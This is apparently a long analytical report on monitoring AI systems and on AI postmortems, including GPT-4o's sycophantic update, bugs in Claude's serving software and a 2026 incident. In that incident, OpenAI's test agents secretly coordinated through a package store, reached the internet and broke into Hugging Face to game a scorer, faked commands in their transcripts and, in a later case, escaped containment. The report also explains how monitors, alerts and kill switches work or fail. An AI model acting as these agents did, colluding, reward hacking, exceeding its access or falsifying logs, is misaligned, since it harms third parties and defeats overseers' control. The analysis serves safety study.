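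OpenAI published the follow-up it had promised on 29 October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. With four layers, the cost formula becomes

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f_1 c_2 + f_1 f_2 c_3 + f_1 f_2 f_3 c_4$$

where each $f$ is the share of its input that a layer passes to the next. An expensive investigation can be affordable if the earlier layers pass on very little.

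Classifiers may also detect things that a monitor reading text would miss. Goodfire reports that its probes for reward hacking caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, although it sells interpretability tools and has an interest in that result. Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three common tests of agents. If the behaviour is that common, even a perfect classifier has to send at least half of what it reads on for further checking, so staging saves at most half the work of checking everything.

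The time from an alert to a halt depends partly on people. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a concern. If the system found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the model could keep running for an hour after the system first flagged the concern.

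OpenAI has since made the last step faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job in which a model generates output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The 35 seconds do not include detection time, which still depends on the classifiers and the investigators.

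### What the 20% figure leaves out

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, with large differences between workloads. The activation classifiers need so little arithmetic that the later monitoring layers probably account for nearly all of this, so $f \times c_2$ is about 0.20 if we treat those layers as one. If investigating activity takes as much compute as generating it did, the classifiers must be passing on about 20% of the activity. If they pass on only 2%, each investigation takes about ten times as much compute as generating the activity it examines. The August announcement gives neither the fraction passed on nor the compute used per investigation.

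This is far more than the 0.8% estimated above for Anthropic's system, but the tasks differ. Anthropic uses its language model to decide whether one conversation about weapons should continue, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow an agent through a long series of commands and work out whether it had permission to run them.

OpenAI also did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. Without that share, nobody outside the company can calculate how much monitoring adds to its total compute. If monitored inference makes up a fraction $m$ of the total, monitoring increases that total by a fraction $0.20 \times m$. The table applies this to an illustrative compute bill of \$10 billion a year.

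| Monitored inference as a share of all compute | Increase in total compute | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | \$100 million |
| 20% | 4% | \$400 million |
| 50% | 10% | \$1 billion |

The share could be well below half even if OpenAI monitored every training run that involves tools. Reinforcement learning uses some of its compute to update the weights, which is not inference, and the requirement does not cover ordinary customer chats. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

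METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the older system's coverage as it stood on 21 July. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR put the share eligible for monitoring at roughly 75 to 94% of agent traffic through one internal interface and 99.2% of internal traffic in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise that produced these estimates. They are shares of agent traffic, so they cannot supply the missing value of $m$.

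OpenAI's researchers had compared activation classifiers in 2025, so the company had the know-how well before it announced that they would run on every token. OpenAI did not say in the August announcement whether its earlier monitoring used them at all. The classifiers take too little compute to explain a delay in using them widely, but the work of investigating what they flag could have been a reason to hesitate.

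## Faults in released models that users noticed first

In 2025 users of ChatGPT and Claude complained about bad answers before OpenAI and Anthropic had worked out what was wrong. Both companies later published postmortems explaining how the faults arose and why nobody caught them sooner. The fault in ChatGPT came from training, while Anthropic traced its faults to three bugs in the software that runs Claude.

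### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when they needed a different answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

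In the reinforcement learning behind such an update, OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. This time it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With only two signals, the reward for an answer would be

$$R = w\,r_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the main signal scores honest criticism 0.9 and flattery 0.3, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal's weight, $w$, is 0.7, honesty scores 0.72 overall and flattery 0.48. If $w$ falls to 0.4, honesty scores 0.54 and flattery 0.66, so training favours flattery. These numbers are made up, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

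OpenAI had tested the combined model, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

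The update may even have done better in the A/B test because of the fault. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. People who enjoy flattery would respond that way.

OpenAI's last check before releasing the update was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI had a warning but released the update because the A/B results were good, a decision it later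 called wrong.

Users complained at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted when announcing the update that the model still "glazes too much", as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports. On 25 April he agreed with a user who had found it "very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

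That gives a time to detect of three days, but the sycophancy had probably started earlier. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the fault began with that version, OpenAI took about a month to recognise it, and the rollback removed only the worst of it.

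OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when A/B results look good. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing, improving the A/B tests and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release.

All of this concerns the model's output and how staff respond to it, which seems right for this fault. In a test that takes minutes to run, OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions to judge 200 poor business plans. If the old version had praised 10% of them and the new version 30%, the standard error of the difference would have been about 4 percentage points, so the 20-point rise would have been unmistakable.

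Training an activation classifier would have required the same insight, since someone would have had to label examples of flattery. Researchers who were not looking for sycophancy could have run the same prompts through both versions of the model and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that had become more active. But this would have given OpenAI only another hint that something was off, and it had already discounted a hint of that kind. Numerical checks on the servers would have found nothing, because the servers were running the model correctly.

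### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic aims for equally good answers everywhere, but each kind of chip needs its own optimised code. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September.

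The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing (how the system spreads requests among servers) greatly increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September and finished extending it to Amazon's cloud service on 18 September. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave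 worse answers to short requests.

Anthropic introduced the second bug on 25 August through a configuration mistake on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might include Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic did not report what share of requests this bug or the next one affected.

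The third bug lay in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. After Claude computes a probability for every token, the software uses top-p sampling to rule out unlikely ones. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens, $S$, whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999:

$$\sum_{t \in S} p_t \geq 0.99$$

It then picks at random from that set. Sorting the probabilities exactly takes time because they are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and "a" a probability of 2%. If approximate top-k drops "Paris", only 5% of the probability is left, and the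 chance of "a" rises to about 40%.

A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden this bug. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) it deployed a fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug in the shortcut.

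Anthropic found this bug frustratingly inconsistent. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports matched the symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which proved only slightly less efficient.

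### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Before deploying a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried the change on a small "canary" group. The evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, for example, the model may correct it, and a benchmark that scores only the final program will count a success even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited for the correction.

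Rare faults are also hard to detect in averages. If a bug affects a fraction $f$ of requests and lowers their success rate by $d$, the overall rate falls by only $f \times d$. Suppose Claude normally completes 70% of tasks and misrouting lowers that by 20 percentage points. While the bug affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 points. An evaluation would need about 656,000 tasks before the change and as many after it for a fall that small to be twice its standard error. At the peak, when the bug affects 16% of requests, it would need about 1,600 before and 1,600 after.

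Even a huge evaluation would miss the routing bug if its requests did not pass through the faulty router. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors of this kind, which suggests that this was part of the problem.

Users' complaints were hard to interpret too. The first ones, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback. Later, the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random decline. Negative reports increased sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change because it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes.

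Engineers also could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong, because Anthropic restricts how and when its staff can see users' exchanges with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. The company says this "protects user privacy but prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions" they need to find or reproduce bugs (quoted in Willison, *17th September 2025*, 2025). Anthropic therefore depended on the users who sent in examples, and it thanked them in its public status report, *Model output quality* (2025), for helping to isolate the faults.

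Still, some of the most useful evidence was not private. Developers could log each request's length, model, chip, software version and server group without storing any of the conversation. The conversation alone might not have been enough to diagnose the compiler bug, because the fault depended on the batch size and on which operations ran nearby.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and had added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised better tools for investigating users' feedback while protecting their privacy, and planned to reuse special-purpose tools from this investigation in future ones.

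### How long detection took

Anthropic did not publish when it recognised each bug, so for Claude the table uses the date Anthropic first deployed a fix for the affected model. The true times to detect may be shorter.

| Fault (2025) | Start | First complaint | Recognised by | Fixed | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April | By 25 April | 27 April | 28–29 April | 3 days |
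| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August | Probably early August | 4 September | 4–18 September | Up to 30 days |
| Corrupted tokens, Opus 4.1 | 25 August | Not dated | 28 August | 28 August | Up to 2.4 days |
| Corrupted tokens, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Not dated | 2 September | 2 September | Up to 8 days |
| Compiler bug, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | Not dated | 4 September | 4 September | Up to 10 days |
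| Compiler bug, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | By 12 September | 12 September | 12 September | Up to 18 days |

The figure for Opus 4.1 comes from a notice that Anthropic posted on 29 August. Willison (2025) quotes it in *30th August 2025* and calculates that the degradation lasted 56.5 hours. By then Anthropic had blamed a rollout of its inference software, yet Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted tokens until 2 September. The compiler bug also remained in Opus 3 for eight days after Anthropic fixed it in Haiku 3.5. With a list of the models that had received each change, engineers would have known where else to look.

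### Which tools would have found Claude's bugs sooner

A counter of short requests arriving at the long-context servers could have triggered an alert about the routing bug on 5 August, when the count should have been close to zero. Testing the outputs of each group of servers separately could also have caught the bug, because good answers from other groups would not have hidden the bad ones.

Activation readings are a plausible alternative here. *DiFR* (2025) describes two ways to check that a server is running a model correctly by comparing its results with those of a trusted copy. Comparing the generated tokens reliably detects misconfigurations in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, while comparing activations can detect subtle numerical errors from a single token. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a random sample of 375 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted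 request. Comparing activations could then expose the fault, but only if the wrong servers computed different activations, and Anthropic's account does not establish whether they did.

The token corruption was visible in the output, and a program can easily spot Thai characters in the answer to an English question. Anthropic's new test does this before deployment. Running the same test on live answers would catch faults that appear only under real traffic, without anyone having to read the conversations.

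For the compiler bug, activation readings would probably have looked normal. The model had already computed its activations and probabilities when the shortcut lost the best token. The most direct check would be inside the sampling code, comparing the highest probability in the shortcut's shortlist $K$ with the highest in the whole vocabulary:

$$\max_{t \in K} p_t \approx \max_t p_t$$

A clear gap means the best token is missing from the shortlist. The check needs little computation compared with the model itself, but this bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so adding the check might have changed or hidden it. A separate program could avoid that by recomputing the probabilities for finished answers and looking for tokens that top-p sampling should have excluded. *DiFR* describes a similar token comparison.

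### Users found the next faults too

Seven months later Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on three changes that had made its coding agent worse. On 4 March 2026 it had lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to reduce delays, and it reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. It fixed the bug 15 days later, on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which harmed coding, and it removed the instruction after four days.

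This time Anthropic could confirm immediately that the software running the model was unaffected. The tools from 2025 may have helped, although the company does not say so. But once again its evaluations did not at first reproduce what users reported. Staff didn't notice the deleted reasoning partly because many were using a different build of Claude Code, and an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most of their sessions. The instruction to give shorter answers had passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

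These faults were in a setting, a piece of session-handling code and a prompt, and Anthropic's remedies match them. More of its staff will use the public version, and it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

### When the log stops recording

Telemetry can fail as well. OpenAI provides business customers with audit logs, which record events such as who created an access key or removed a user. In November 2025 it split a large service into smaller ones, one of which lacked a setting needed to publish its logs. OpenAI (2026) explains in a status report that this smaller service silently dropped the events. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring of log publication, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events.

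OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer, after the fault had gone unnoticed for between 81 and 110 days, depending on when in November it began. It opened an incident at 16:47 on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix 2 hours and 17 minutes later. OpenAI could rebuild some of the missing entries from other databases, but it permanently lost the record of who had made each change and from what IP address. It has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event and is storing those details in a second place.

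An activation classifier could fail in the same way. If a software update disconnected its hook, it would raise no alerts, and the dashboard would look the same as on a day without misuse. Counting alerts would reveal the failure slowly, because a classifier that normally raises two a day will raise none on about 14% of days by chance ($e^{-2}$). Chance would become a very unlikely explanation only after about three and a half days without alerts. Counting the tokens the classifier scores would reveal the failure within minutes. Sending it a known example of misuse every hour would also test whether its alerts still reach anyone, as long as the warning about a missed example is sent by a different route.

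## How OpenAI's agents went undetected in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran to supply them with software, and then went online to look for ways to cheat. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

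On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI found out what its agents had been doing, about a week after Hugging Face shut them out. Some of its staff had seen warning signs almost two months earlier.

### The signals and their dates

OpenAI's technical report gives the times of the main events, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds some of what staff knew. The table's last column shows the number of days until 19 July, when a security alert started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity.

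| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it at the time | Days to 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message asking other agents for a file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | 68 |
| 26 May | Agents get unintended access to the internet | An internal team, in late May, which also saw an agent using the message board | 54 |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | On-call staff | 22 |
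| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable | Security staff, from 5 July | 15 |

How long detection took depends on what counts as the fault. Agents that should have been isolated began communicating on 12 May, 68 days before the investigation that recognised the problem. A team saw some of this after about 14 days, so for the other 54 days at least one group at OpenAI knew that an agent had used the message board and that agents were reaching the internet. The break-in itself took nine days to detect, from 11 July to 20 July.

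The first messages in the 68-day period came from training runs, and the later ones mostly from evaluations. Security staff rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, which happened to erase the message board, and agents started a new one on 8 July. OpenAI had trained the experimental model while agents could use the old board. It later found that in one of the training runs behind that model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared data with one another, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. An earlier response might therefore have changed what the model learned, as well as ending the behaviour sooner.

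Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

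### Monitors that covered other work

By March 2026, OpenAI was already monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. It read everything an agent saw and did, including the chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to avoid detection, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

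The ExploitGym agents did similar things four months later. At the time, OpenAI was running these monitors on many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations. The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, so it could be accurate even though the evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitoring.

OpenAI says it put this work first because it considered the work riskiest, as it can combine advanced models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The evaluations ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to contain any harm. This explains the priority, but the ExploitGym agents also had tools, advanced abilities and a connection to a shared internal service.

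They also had fewer safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That justifies removing anything that interferes with the agent, but not removing a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts staff, since the agent would behave the same with or without it.

In its August accounts, OpenAI does not say whether its monitors covered the May training runs in which agents first left messages. If they did, they either missed the behaviour or raised alerts that had no effect. If they did not, the gap in coverage extended beyond the evaluations.

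The monitors missing from the evaluations read text, so they did not need access to the model's activations. The incident is evidence about the consequences of extending monitoring late, and it does not show that reading activations would have helped. OpenAI's newer system begins with activation classifiers, but OpenAI does not separate their contribution from that of the text monitors when it describes how the system would have handled the incident.

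### Would the later monitors have caught the agents?

OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would, if running in July, have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Staff would therefore have been paged by early morning on 10 July, about nine days before the alert that started the actual investigation.

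There are good reasons to take this seriously. The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One agent preparing to attack Hugging Face wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The monitor would also have had many chances. Within three hours of the first request for help on the July message board, 53 agents had posted there, and the breach was still two days away. If a monitor recognised the problem in only one agent in ten, and its misses were independent, the chance of catching at least one of the 53 would be

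$$1 - 0.9^{53} \approx 99.6\%$$

The misses would not be independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model and reasoned in similar ways. Even so, a monitor would not have needed to be very sensitive.

The test may still overstate how well the later system would have done. OpenAI used its investigation's findings to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and a monitor adjusted to fit one incident will usually do better on that incident than on the next. OpenAI describes these adjustments as part of its review of old transcripts, and does not say how many are also in the system it credits with the earlier warning. The claim is also about the August system, so it does not establish what would have happened if OpenAI had only extended its existing monitors to the evaluations.

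False alarms are a bigger uncertainty. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so even those that stay within the rules produce transcripts full of suspicious reasoning. OpenAI reports that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged ExploitGym responses as unsafe, so they could not have picked out the agents that had gone beyond the task. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of them to staff, there would be 200 false alerts, which would take 100 hours to check at 30 minutes each. After dismissing the first 50, staff might well have dismissed a real one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its test.

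OpenAI also tried auto-review, a tool it offers to customers, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI built the tool for another purpose and does not mention adjusting it to fit the incident. But the transcripts came from agents involved in the break-in, so this test doesn't measure false alarms either.

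### Alerts that did not stop the tests

Another explanation for the delay is that OpenAI had enough warning and did not act on it. The team that noticed the message board in late May knew about two of the main elements of the later attack. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or what the communication meant.

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, much earlier than OpenAI says its later monitors would have paged staff. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

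On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had internet access again.

Each decision is easier to understand without hindsight. Network scanning is not obviously alarming from an agent that OpenAI has told to hack something. The July responders treated the compromise as a security flaw and fixed it, but left in place the model and the impossible tasks that had led agents to look for flaws. (The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.) OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security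 incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

The failure to escalate and the missing monitors explain different periods. Before 7 July, staff had alerts and observations, and the main failure was in connecting them and deciding what to do. OpenAI reports no alert about the evaluations from 8 July until 19 July, although agents were attacking first Hugging Face and then OpenAI's own network. Monitors on the evaluations would have helped most in that period. The evidence for the failure to escalate is stronger because OpenAI has documented it, whereas the benefit of monitors is an estimate. If the people who restarted the tests had known what the May team and the June responders knew, they might have kept the tests switched off.

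The alert that worked came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the evaluations until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The company is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will also name the teams that must respond and the people who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity by default, so the on-call staff of 27 June would today need a reason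 to let the run continue. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz argues that monitoring is not an acceptable medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to escape and keep getting better at it. He was discussing OpenAI's decision to pause another internal deployment while it built safeguards. The July agents are not a strong test of his argument because they wrote down their intentions, and it would matter more for a model that didn't.

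Others have asked whether OpenAI will let people see and report its problems. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, whose names appear first on the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The three said they feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI said that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that their safety concerns were not the reason. Clearer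 escalation rules will work only if employees feel safe using them, whichever side is right about the firings.

### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on site, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked mainly from 1.2 million entries copied from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' original reasoning.

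These records were enough to reconstruct most of the attack. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could follow how agents divided the work and handed off tasks, and could also study their motives. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to calculate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not obtained legitimately.

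To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

The investigators would have had a much poorer picture from the first visit alone. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a much broader set for the third visit. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had assigned work to many of the others.

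Several gaps remained after the third visit:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and compute available, so the investigators estimated them.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the virtual computers had reset.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that agents had faked. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
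- A large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators did not learn why.

The faked commands matter because a text monitor can be no more reliable than the transcript it reads. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, unless the two accounts refer to different logs. But the agents did not seem to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it could still have found the plan to fake a command.

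The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the material, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

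The investigators could not query the experimental model that ran most of the other agents. OpenAI had locked away the model's weights and said that its own researchers could not use it either, so the investigators could not rerun the transcripts through the model to recover its activations.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded three subjects from the outside report's scope: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had run its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The report therefore cannot establish whether the later monitors would have given a day's warning, or why staff did not act on the alerts.

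### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls and reviewed the rest case by case. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the experimental model behind the attack. Four days later, staff found another copy from the same family still running, after reporting that the family had been shut down.

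OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI acted partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. By then, its new monitoring requirement covered evaluations like the ones in July.

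The second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, during a training run, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

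OpenAI seems to have had trouble stopping the agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI says the training pause ended on 1 October, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then barred internet access during frontier training.

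OpenAI has not given a figure for what this cost. In August it said that strengthening its research environments had required substantial engineering work, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". That work included rebuilding sandboxes, closing network routes and moving research to new systems, so only part of the cost came from adding monitors late. Astra would have needed some of the work whether or not the July agents had been caught, because it required stronger security. But OpenAI had to do much of the work while training was stopped, and it might have avoided some of that delay by extending its monitors to the evaluations in the spring.

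## What studies of ordinary software show about late monitoring

Other software companies also add monitors after something has gone wrong. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than 300 Microsoft services, reports that cloud teams create monitors for particular situations mostly as follow-up work after an incident. That sample is far larger than the few AI systems whose developers have published postmortems. Other research on ordinary software helps show how much more a company pays if it builds its tools late, which those postmortems rarely do.

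### What was missing at Microsoft

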